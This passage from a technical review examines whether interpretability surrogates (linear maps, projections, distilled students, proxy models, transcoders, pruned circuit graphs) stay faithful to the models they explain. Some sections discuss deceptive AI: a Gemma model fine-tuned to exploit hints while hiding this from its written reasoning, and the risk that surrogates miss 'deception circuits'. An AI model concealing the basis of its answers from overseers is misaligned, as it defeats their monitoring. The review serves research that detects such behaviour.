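Swish, a common activation function defined as $f(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, shows how little this guarantees. At $x=-2$ the sigmoid is 0.119, and freezing it there gives the linear map $0.119x$. The table compares this map with the tangent at the same point and with a simple LIME-style fit that gives equal weight to Swish's outputs at −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0.

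| | Slope at −2 | Output at −2 | Output at −1.5 | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.09 | −0.238 | −0.274 | 1.762 |
| Frozen map | +0.12 | −0.238 | −0.179 | 0.238 |
| Tangent | −0.09 | −0.238 | −0.284 | −0.602 |
| Fit from −4 to 0 | +0.002 | −0.144 | −0.143 | −0.137 |

Raising $x$ from −2 to −1.5 lowers the original's output but raises the frozen map's. The frozen map matches the original's output at one point, but it gives the wrong sign for any small change from there. The tangent matches both the output and the slope at that point, so it works for small changes. The fit matches neither the output nor the slope at −2, but it has the smallest average error of the three over its five points. All three are far off at $x = 2$.

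It is also easy to build a linear map that is exact at one point. For any function, the matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ maps the input $x$ to the output $y$, and so do infinitely many others. Golden's map may be more informative than these, but if so, it is because the rule for building it uses the model's own weights, not because it matches the output.

Golden broke the maps down into their strongest directions and translated these into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". These are plausible, but any map that produces the right output has to point towards likely next words. Golden acknowledges that the map would be very different for an input a short distance away, and argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always vectors of actual tokens. But someone who asks what the answer depends on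 usually wants to know what would happen with other tokens, and every new prompt needs a new map.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the data

A surrogate can also approximate a model over a whole dataset. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines a network's linearity score as

$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

where $g$ is the best linear approximation of the network $f$. This is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained, applied to the whole model. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on $x\sin x$ between −4 and 4. The function is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat, and the score was about zero.

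A network predicted medical insurance costs with an $R^2$ of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. A linear surrogate of the network matched most of its behavior, with a linearity score of 0.92, but had an $R^2$ of only 0.67 on actual costs. The surrogate missed the part of the network's behavior that made it more accurate than the directly fitted linear model.

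Some loss was inevitable, because a linear surrogate can't fit the data better than the best linear model. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the data used for scoring, most of the network's error would be linear, and a linear correction would raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. The drop seems more likely to come from differences between the training and test samples or from an imperfect fit.

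The figures 0.92 and 0.67 measure different things. An auditor who wants to know why an insurer's network quotes a certain price needs a surrogate that matches the network, including its mistakes. Such a surrogate is of little use to someone who wants to know what drives medical costs, who should study the data instead.

Eshbaugh's housing experiment shows how the two can separate. The network learned to predict Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range. Its linearity score was about 0.65 both there and in the top 10%, which it had not seen in training. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error on prices was larger than the network's (0.72 against 0.52). In the top range it was smaller (0.84 against 0.93). The linearity score gave no warning of this reversal. (In the bottom 10%, the score itself fell to 0.29.)

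### Bracket matching with four dimensions

Low-dimensional surrogates keep the original's nonlinear steps but discard most of the information that passes through them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test of whether such surrogates stay faithful on new inputs.

The models were two-layer transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 levels deep. They had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. They appeared to use the first attention layer to work out the nesting depth at each position, and the second to find the latest opening bracket at the right depth.

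Each attention score can be written as $q^\top k$, where the query $q$ comes from the receiving position and the key $k$ from the supplying one. Both vectors had 32 dimensions here. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Projection: they collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the directions that accounted for most of their size (the top singular vectors), and discarded the rest. If the columns of $V_r$ are the first $r$ of these directions, the score becomes $q^\top V_rV_r^\top k$.
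- Clustering: they replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention: they gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This method doesn't depend on any data.

They then compared each surrogate with the original on familiar bracket structures with different bracket types, on new structures, and on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original was almost perfect on new structures and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

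With four of the 32 dimensions, the surrogate made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar structures, but it often disagreed with the original on new ones. Surrogates built by clustering showed the same pattern. The strings with familiar structures were much shorter than most of the others, but the gap also appeared on new structures of similar length. With eight dimensions, the surrogate did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. A researcher who relied on these surrogates would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

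One-hot attention differed from the original in the other direction, with slightly higher accuracy on deeper nesting, though it matched the original on familiar and new structures. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore didn't guarantee matching it on another.

### Why the errors go both ways

The projections lost information that the original needed. One of the strongest directions in the queries and keys encoded whether the depth was odd or even. If brackets never nested more than two levels deep, a surrogate that kept only this direction would make no mistakes. With a third level, it would confuse levels one and three. The real surrogates made similar errors, often attending to brackets whose depth was off by an even number.

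For a given number of directions, the top singular vectors reconstruct the sample with the smallest possible squared error. Squared error, like the fraction of variance unexplained, measures the size of what is left out, so the dropped directions may still be important.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why the missing directions matter more on new inputs. Deeply nested strings may use directions that hardly appear in the training strings, in which case fitting the surrogate to a wider range of inputs should help. Other directions may be present in the training data but weak, because the feature is rare or hard to compute. More data wouldn't necessarily recover these. Barez and colleagues ask whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a surrogate can conclude that the original model is safe. They can't if the surrogate is a projection, because a projection is likely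 to discard a mechanism that is rarely active on the data used for fitting.

One-hot attention instead removed a flaw in the original. On deeper strings, the original often attended most to the correct bracket but also spread attention over others. If the correct bracket's score is 2 higher than each of the others, it gets 79% of the attention when there are two others, but only 42% when there are ten. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. This made the surrogate closer than the original to the ideal bracket-matching algorithm, and therefore less useful for predicting the original's failures.

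### Completing code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on larger models, which had four layers with four attention heads each and predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and simplified one head at a time. When the original model's prediction was correct, the surrogates agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. In code written by people, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the model may not need to find the matching opening bracket.

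The gap between Java and the other languages was larger when the next token was a closing bracket or a word that had already appeared in the function, and smaller when it was a space or a Java keyword. For repeated words, simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. This head seems to carry out induction, a copying mechanism that attribution graphs don't show when they hold attention fixed.

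Copying a name requires attending to exactly the right earlier position, and a small error in the attention scores can shift attention to the wrong one. A space or a keyword can usually be predicted from several nearby clues, so the model can still predict it correctly when one head loses some precision. This would explain why surrogates fail most on tasks that resemble algorithms.

Friedman and colleagues also trained models to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. They found no gap when the new instructions used a familiar verb in new combinations, and a small one when the sequences were longer than in training. They used only small models and simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects.

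### Evidence from larger models

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) estimates that in Llama-3.1-8B, the outputs of a middle attention layer effectively use about 60% of the available dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream use about 90%. A surrogate with a handful of dimensions therefore discards most of the directions the model uses, though a single task may need only a few of them.

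The number of dimensions needed seems to depend on the task. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports cutting the internal states of Llama2-70B to one, two or five dimensions while the model sorted texts into categories. With two categories, even one dimension was sometimes enough. With three categories, cutting to one or two dimensions could reduce accuracy in later layers, and with six categories it reduced accuracy in every layer. These results again concern accuracy rather than agreement with the original model, and they don't compare familiar with unfamiliar inputs.

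*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) does test unfamiliar inputs. It asks whether features that causally contribute to a language model's answers on familiar inputs can predict whether its answers to unfamiliar ones will be correct. They predicted errors better than features without a causal role, according to Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

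Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other required proper nesting. The string ")(" passes only the first. Some models had attention heads that tracked, on familiar strings, whether closing brackets had ever outnumbered opening ones. These models usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, but disabling the heads showed that some types had been suppressing that rule instead of supporting it. The attention patterns predicted the models' behaviour, but a surrogate that used them to carry out the nesting rule would have had the mechanism wrong.

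The effect of disabling a head on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with the effect of disabling it on new ones.

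## Can a distilled student or another model stand in for the original?

Linear and low-dimensional surrogates are easy to study because they are so restricted. In distillation, by contrast, the surrogate (the student) can be any type of model, as long as it learns from the outputs of the original model (the teacher). The student is often a smaller neural network that takes less compute to run. It can also be a type of model that people can read. Vidal and Ferry's examples are decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and generalized additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input.

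Students usually learn from the teacher's probabilities and not only from its final answers. If the teacher's logits are $f_i$, its probabilities at temperature $T$ are

$$p_i^T=\frac{e^{f_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}},$$

and training minimizes the KL divergence between these and the student's own. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 4. At a higher temperature, the student therefore learns more about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

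This loss doesn't measure whether the student reproduces the teacher's internal steps. Vidal and Ferry also describe the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform almost equally well while relying on different features. Even a student with excellent scores may be one of many possible students, each of which would suggest a different explanation of the teacher's answers.

### A readable student for medical codes

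*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) describes a readable student trained to imitate DR-CAML, a neural network with over six million parameters. DR-CAML takes the summary of a patient's hospital stay and gives a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. For each code, the student has a linear model that predicts the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability from the words in the summary, ignoring their order. Unlike LIME, which fits a new model around each input, the student covers the whole dataset.

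On new summaries, the student's outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's. Its AUC was 0.995, meaning it almost always scored a code DR-CAML assigned higher than one DR-CAML didn't. But the F1 score, which compares the actual assignments, was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. The AUC can be high while the F1 score is low because there are so many codes. If DR-CAML assigns 15 of them to a patient, an AUC of 0.995 still means that about 45 unassigned codes outrank a typical assigned one. Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the student quite faithful and attribute the low F1 score partly to outputs that aren't proper probabilities.

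All these scores measure output fidelity, but the student's form prevents it from representing some mechanisms the original could use. DR-CAML processes sequences of neighbouring words, so it can treat "no pneumonia" differently from "pneumonia". The student can only add a weight for "no" to a weight for "pneumonia", so researchers can't use it to find out how DR-CAML handles negation.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues also tested whether the explanations, which were 14-word excerpts from the summary, looked sensible. A classifier trained on one clinician's ratings classified 65 of the student's 99 excerpts as informative, compared with 48 of DR-CAML's. The classifier was right only about 67% of the time, and the difference became much less certain once the researchers accounted for its errors. If the difference is real, the student's excerpts may be more informative than the text DR-CAML actually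 relied on, which would make them less faithful as explanations of DR-CAML.

One suggested reply to Rudin's objection to surrogates is to check whether the student and teacher agree on the particular prediction that someone wants explained. This is useful, but it can't catch a student that reaches the same prediction for a different reason.

### Students that don't match their teachers

A neural student with enough capacity could in principle copy its teacher exactly. Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that such students can still make very different predictions from their teachers. The clearest case is self-distillation, where the two have the same architecture. Copying the teacher's weights would give a perfect match, but training doesn't find that solution, and the student often does better than the teacher on new data. Haskins and Adams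 (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, summarize the reason as a training objective that is hard to optimize. (When the teacher is a large ensemble of models, Stanton and colleagues found that a closer match did go with higher accuracy.)

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports similar evidence for language models. Students that agreed more with their teachers did worse on two sets of arithmetic problems. However, the paper measures whether student and teacher reason alike by comparing the text of their responses, so a student that followed the same steps in different words could score lower.

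If a student outperforms its teacher, researchers can't use it to study the teacher's mistakes that it corrected. A transcoder that is more accurate than the original model has the same drawback.

Training also doesn't push a student that starts from random weights to learn anything that never affects the outputs it trains on. Suppose a teacher contains instructions for making a poison but always refuses to give them. A student trained on the refusals can learn to refuse without learning the instructions, and an auditor who searched the student for them could wrongly conclude that the teacher doesn't contain them either. But a student trained on the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than its answers, might pick up a tendency that nobody noticed in the teacher.

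### Two circuits in a smaller GPT-2

The best-studied pair is GPT-2, with 12 layers, and DistilGPT-2, with six. DistilGPT-2 started its training from a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) searched DistilGPT-2 for two circuits that other researchers had already traced in GPT-2. One identifies the recipient in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer should be "Mary". The other completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the answer should be a number above 32.

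| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names: correct answers | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Names: logit of the right name minus the wrong one | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Years: correct answers | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Years: total probability of later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

DistilGPT-2 scores below the 50% expected from guessing on the name task, so it tends to pick the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that it favours whichever name occurs more often. In GPT-2, late attention heads called name movers attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Some DistilGPT-2 heads had attention patterns that correlated with a name mover's at up to 0.78, but none of the matched heads favoured the right name.

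The year circuit seems to have survived distillation. A head in the student's layer 4 has almost the same attention pattern as GPT-2's comparison head in layer 9 (counting from 0), with a correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student remapping the mechanism into its shallower network. They suggest, as a candidate explanation, that distillation keeps circuits that fit into the student's depth and destroys those that don't.

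A simpler explanation for the match is that the student's head probably began training as a copy of the teacher's. One of the paper's layer pairings matches the student's layer 4 with the teacher's layer 9, and the matching heads are both number 1 in their layer. If so, the result shows that distillation can preserve a head, but not that a student trained only on outputs would rediscover it. Missing layers would also be a weaker explanation for the loss of the name circuit, because three of GPT-2's five name movers are in layers 9 and 11, which the student probably inherited too.

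Haskins and Adams compared the same two models on continuing number sequences hidden among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal cut the model's preference for the right answer by at least 20%. The student relied more heavily on fewer components, combined several functions in a single component, and had no counterpart to a GPT-2 head that attends to earlier members of the sequence. Haskins and Adams found similar changes between BERT and its student, and between Llama 3.1 8B and a student half its size. They also report similar patterns of transfer on the name task. This is hard to reconcile with the total collapse Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe.

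Anyone who studied DistilGPT-2 to learn about GPT-2 would thus get roughly the right idea of how GPT-2 compares years but the wrong idea of how it picks names. The models' average score on CKA, a standard measure of how similar two models' internal representations are, was 0.92 out of 1, so overall similarity doesn't reveal this problem. A simple accuracy test on the name task does, so researchers should at least test the student on the behaviour they want to explain. Passing such a test isn't enough, however. The student passes on the year task, but nobody has yet checked its whole route from the first year to the answer.

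Training can push a student towards the teacher's mechanism. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024) found that ordinary students tend to rely on spurious correlations. Matching the teacher's Jacobian, which Olah tried with transcoders, reduced this tendency but didn't guarantee that the mechanism would transfer. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains parts of the student to behave like the corresponding parts of a known circuit in the teacher. Its students outperformed those trained on outputs alone, and their mechanisms were closer to the teacher's. But researchers must already understand the circuit to use this method, so the resulting student is little help in discovering one.

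### Open models as surrogates for closed ones

To find out how well an open model can stand in for a closed one, Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of passages that each come with a true-or-false question. For each prompt $x$, they computed a model's log-odds,

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true})-\log P(\text{false}),$$

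then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change, $\Delta\ell=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without the sentence})$. They call this change the sentence's attribution. It measures how much the answer depended on that sentence. The fidelity of one model to another is the squared correlation ($r^2$) between their values. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

| Level | Comparison between two models | Median $r^2$ |
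|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.72 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.45 |
| Mechanism | Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 |
| Mechanism | How far a deletion moves the final internal state | 0.84 |
| Mechanism | How far that movement points towards "true" or "false" | 0.20 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention against the other's attributions | 0.002 |

The mechanism rows cover only pairs of open models. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for attributions.

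An attribution fidelity of 0.45 is well above chance but far from a match. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role and position, on prompts where the models gave the same answers, and fidelity was still 0.175. They also reran the same models and found that noise between runs would allow a fidelity of at least 0.91. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median fidelity was only 0.17.

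The two rows about the final internal state help to explain the disagreement. If a deletion changes that state by $\Delta z$, and $v$ is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then

$$\Delta\ell=\Delta z\cdot v=\|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z,v).$$

A deletion can move the state a long way without affecting the answer if the movement is at right angles to $v$. The models largely agreed on how far each deletion moved the state, but not on whether it moved towards "true" or "false". Much of the agreement on distance came from the fixed instructions in the prompt, whose removal disturbs every model. When only sentences in the passage were counted, agreement on distance fell from 0.84 to 0.60.

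The 0.002 figure for attention slightly overstates its failure. Attention is never negative, while a sentence can push the answer either way, so attention could at best predict the size of the effect. Average attention explained about 20% of the variance in that size, and less for sentences in the passage. Still, two models can attend to the same sentences without using them in the same way.

### Agreement on the right answer

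The gap between predictions and attributions is partly an artefact of pooling questions with different answers. Suppose two models both have log-odds around 5 when the answer is true and around −5 when it is false, and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. Over all questions, their $r^2$ is 0.74, close to the 0.72 on BoolQ. Among questions with the same answer it is 0, because the models have nothing in common beyond agreeing on the answers.

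Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each answer:

| Questions | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Answer is true | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer is false | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Answer is true, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Answer is false, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap almost disappears, then reverses. The reversal may not mean much, because selecting questions that both models got right also narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself tends to lower the correlation. But the popular summary of such results, that models agree on the answer and disagree on why, needs qualifying. The attribution column alone supports a sounder conclusion, which is that in every subset, one model's attributions accounted for only about half of the variation in another's.

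Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs of models, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with agreement on attributions.

### Knowing when to trust the surrogate

A median also hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the most influential sentence was the same for both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the two models relied on the same sentence.

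This works mainly when the answer is "true", because one sentence in the passage usually states the answer. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, which deleting a sentence can't reveal. Qwen was also a poor guide to other models' mistakes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two had the same top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even among the prompts that looked most promising. When both gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence 66% to 80% of the time.

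Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models' token probabilities aren't public, so nobody can check an open surrogate for them in this way.

### A proxy with over 90% fidelity

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. The method is to explain expensive models such as GPT-4o by running LIME, or a similar method called Kernel SHAP, on cheap open models. Each explanation requires running a model on 1,000 altered copies of the input, which is expensive with GPT-4o. The paper reports over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost.

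An open model replaces the closed one, and a linear model then replaces the open one. Liu and colleagues compare the linear model directly with the closed model, so they don't have to work out how the errors of the two steps combine.

Their measure differs from that of Chlenski and colleagues in several ways. For one, it counts how often the linear model predicts the closed model's label on altered inputs, not whether the two models give each word the same importance. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "good". One model's log-odds for a positive rating are 3 for "superb" plus 1 for "good" minus 0.5, and the other model swaps the 3 and the 1. Both rate the review as positive unless both words are missing, so each predicts the other's labels perfectly, even though they disagree about which word matters more.

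The 90% is also relative to the accuracy of the closed model's own LIME explanation, which is itself an approximation. Liu and colleagues accept an open model as a proxy for a task only if a statistical test indicates that it reaches 90% on average, and they use it only on inputs where both models give the same answer. The reported 90% therefore partly reflects the threshold for accepting a proxy.

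Finally, a guess that ignores the input can score well if most altered inputs get the same label. When models had to label sentences as positive or negative, explanations from the smallest Qwen model predicted GPT-4o mini's labels correctly only 12.7% of the time. Reversing those predictions would give 87.3% accuracy, slightly above the 86.9% from the much larger Qwen 7B's explanations. The reversal probably works because the smallest model gives nearly every altered sentence one label and GPT-4o mini gives most of them the other. For GPT-4o, reversing the predictions would give only 73.6% accuracy, compared with 89.3% from Qwen 7B's explanations, so in that case the explanations do add information.

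How well another model can stand in for the original also depends on the task. On high-school chemistry questions, Qwen 7B's explanations predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered questions 58.6% of the time, or 73.4% after Liu and colleagues removed the questions on which the two models disagreed. Most other models' explanations predicted their own answers between 86% and 90% of the time.

A proxy can still be good enough for a practical job. Liu and colleagues used explanations to decide which worked examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts without losing more than 10% of its performance. With the proxies' explanations, they could cut about 92% as much as with GPT-4o's own, compared with about 75% when cutting at random. A mistake here leaves the prompt slightly longer than necessary. But an auditor who wants to know which sentence led a closed model to a particular decision needs the kind of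 agreement that Chlenski and colleagues measured.

### Old transcoders on a fine-tuned model

The model most similar to a fine-tuned model is usually the one developers started from. Training new transcoders after every round of fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so it would help if the old ones still worked. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar make use of the places where the old transcoders fail.

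Singhal and Kumar trained the small model Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without admitting it. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, yet its written reasoning never mentioned the hints. They then applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original Gemma to the fine-tuned version. Where the transcoders failed to reconstruct the activations, mostly in layers 20 to 23, they inferred that fine-tuning had added new computation. Two transcoder features were active on every prompt they tested in the fine-tuned model, but never in the original.

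A failed reconstruction can have another cause. Let $x'$ be the input to an MLP in the fine-tuned model and $\hat y$ the transcoder's reconstruction of the output. The error is then

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{new}}(x')-\hat y=\underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{new}}(x')-\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{old}}(x')}_{\text{change in the MLP}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{old}}(x')-\hat y}_{\text{transcoder's own error}}.$$

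Only the change in the MLP is new computation at that layer. The transcoder's own error can grow because earlier layers now produce inputs unlike those in its training data. Researchers could separate these two effects by running the old MLP on $x'$. A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. If fine-tuning altered only the attention layers, every MLP would still compute the same function, and the transcoders might reproduce the MLPs' outputs as well as before.

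Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of extra error was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (a correlation of 0.971), which they consider proof that the model hides hints in the same way whatever they contain. But they also report that the signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change from fine-tuning, and that the transcoders couldn't distinguish it from harmless changes in format. A change in format would affect prompts with correct and incorrect hints alike, so it could produce the high correlation without any concealment. A copy of Gemma fine-tuned the same way on questions without hints would be a better baseline than the original, because it would probably share most of the change in format.

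## How much is lost between a circuit graph and the claim made from it?

The last steps from a language model to a published finding involve no further training, but they could make the finding unfaithful to the model even if the attribution graph were perfectly faithful. An algorithm cuts the graph down to a readable size. Researchers then name the remaining features, merge them into groups, and describe the result in a sentence.

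### Pruning the graph

The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the most influential ones until they account for a chosen share of it, normally 80%. It then thins out the edges in a similar way. By default, about one node in ten and one edge in 500 remain. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They pruned one graph, for an acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", at four settings:

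| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here counts pruned nodes as errors. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, but pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Completeness measures each step separately, so if it were 58% at every step, only about a third would be accounted for over two steps.

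A circuit small enough for people to read also depends on the pruning method. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares several methods for cross-layer transcoders and finds that they perform about equally well only when circuits have 400 or more features. Its main tests stop at 200 features because larger circuits are hard to interpret.

The diagrams in papers contain only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. Leaving these out is a sensible way to show what is interesting about a circuit, but nobody knows how complete the diagrams are.

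### Circuits small enough to interpret

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did score the circuits they interpreted. They used sparse autoencoder features to trace how two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, choose between singular and plural verbs. To score a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured the model's preference $m$ for the right verb:

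$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. To explain even half of it with neurons took around 1,500 and 50,000. But the circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand, for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", were smaller. They had 86 and 223 nodes, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21. (The higher scores seem to be averages over four kinds of sentence, so the difference may not come from size alone.)

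In the annotated circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular, others mark where the clause about the teacher ends, and others promote the matching verb. This account is clear and plausible, but the circuits it describes reproduce about a fifth of the behaviour. It may still be right about the parts it includes. Marks and colleagues found that removing a few nodes from their circuits eliminated the models' performance, so some of the features are necessary.

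Marks and colleagues made two choices that inflated the scores. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. They also kept error nodes in the circuits, and removing those for the residual stream severely reduced performance.

### Names and groups

Arithmetic is one of the few areas where researchers can check a feature's name against everything it should apply to. Ameisen and colleagues plotted features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next in the examples of ordinary text they had looked at. The plot showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They also struggled to tell apart features that respond to rough sizes on different scales. They wonder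 how much worse their mistakes must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features", which nobody can plot this way.

A common way to test a feature's name is to check whether it predicts where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld point out that this can't distinguish a name that describes the feature from one that describes something correlated with it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends testing names on difficult negative examples. For the name "sum ends in 5", 12 + 13 would be such an example, because the name predicts activity but the feature should be inactive.

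Automated labelling makes it practical to name millions of features, but Barez and colleagues warn that one labelling model can repeat the same mistake across all of them. They suggest that experts review a random sample of the labels, perhaps 5%, without knowing which have already passed other checks.

Grouping features can also hide differences between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher can still draw a box called "say 'during'" for each prompt, but the boxes may contain different features, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another. Features also became less general as transcoders got larger, so a transcoder with lower error may need more grouping by hand. Some groups include features with mixed meanings, such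 as one in the "Michael Jordan" group that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues don't score their groupings and leave readers to judge them.

More is lost when researchers choose which cases to publish. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They describe these cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. Such a case can show that a mechanism operates somewhere, but not how often. For example, they found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words.

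### Changing a feature in the original

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network need not use a feature, however well a description fits it. To test whether it does, researchers find the feature in the surrogate, change the original's activity in the same direction, and compare the effect with the graph's prediction. If a transcoder feature has activation $a$ and writes along $d^\ell$ at layer $\ell$, changing its activation to $a'$ changes the MLP's output to

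$$y^\ell_{\text{new}}=y^\ell+(a'-a)\,d^\ell.$$

Ameisen and colleagues do this over a range of layers and then run the rest of the original model with attention fixed. They start from the original model's output $y^\ell$, which leaves the transcoder's errors unchanged. If they started from the transcoder's reconstruction, the result would mix the effects of the change and of those errors.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path produces the last digit of the answer and others produce its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Both results support the claim that the paths are largely separate, but only the first supports the more exact account of how the last digit changes.

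For single features, the rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and measured effect means that the predicted ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the measured one. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse. But Ameisen and colleagues made each change at the feature's own layer and the next two, and held the MLP outputs in that range fixed, so direct effects within the range agree with the graph almost automatically. This probably raises the correlation. Mazur and colleagues report comparable results for the image generator FLUX.1, but they took their 86 target features from their case studies rather than from an independent sample.

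The tests behind individual published findings are usually coarser. Researchers change a whole group of features at once and check whether other groups and the answer move in the expected direction. This can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the graph predicts that each of three features raises an output by 1. In the original model, one raises it by 4, one has no effect, and one lowers it by 1. Suppressing all three lowers the output by 3, as predicted, although the graph is wrong about every feature.

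Ameisen and colleagues also try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, which gives a false claim more chances to pass. Suppose a group has no systematic effect on the answer, and a change at any of ten layers is equally likely to raise or lower the answer's probability. If the layers were independent, at least one would show the predicted fall 99.9% of the time. Neighbouring layers tend to behave alike, so the risk is lower than that. Trying several layers is still reasonable, because a cross-layer feature writes to many of them and no single choice captures its whole effect. It would be fairer to choose the layer on some prompts and test it on others. Lindsey and colleagues did at least fix their names and groups before they measured any effects.

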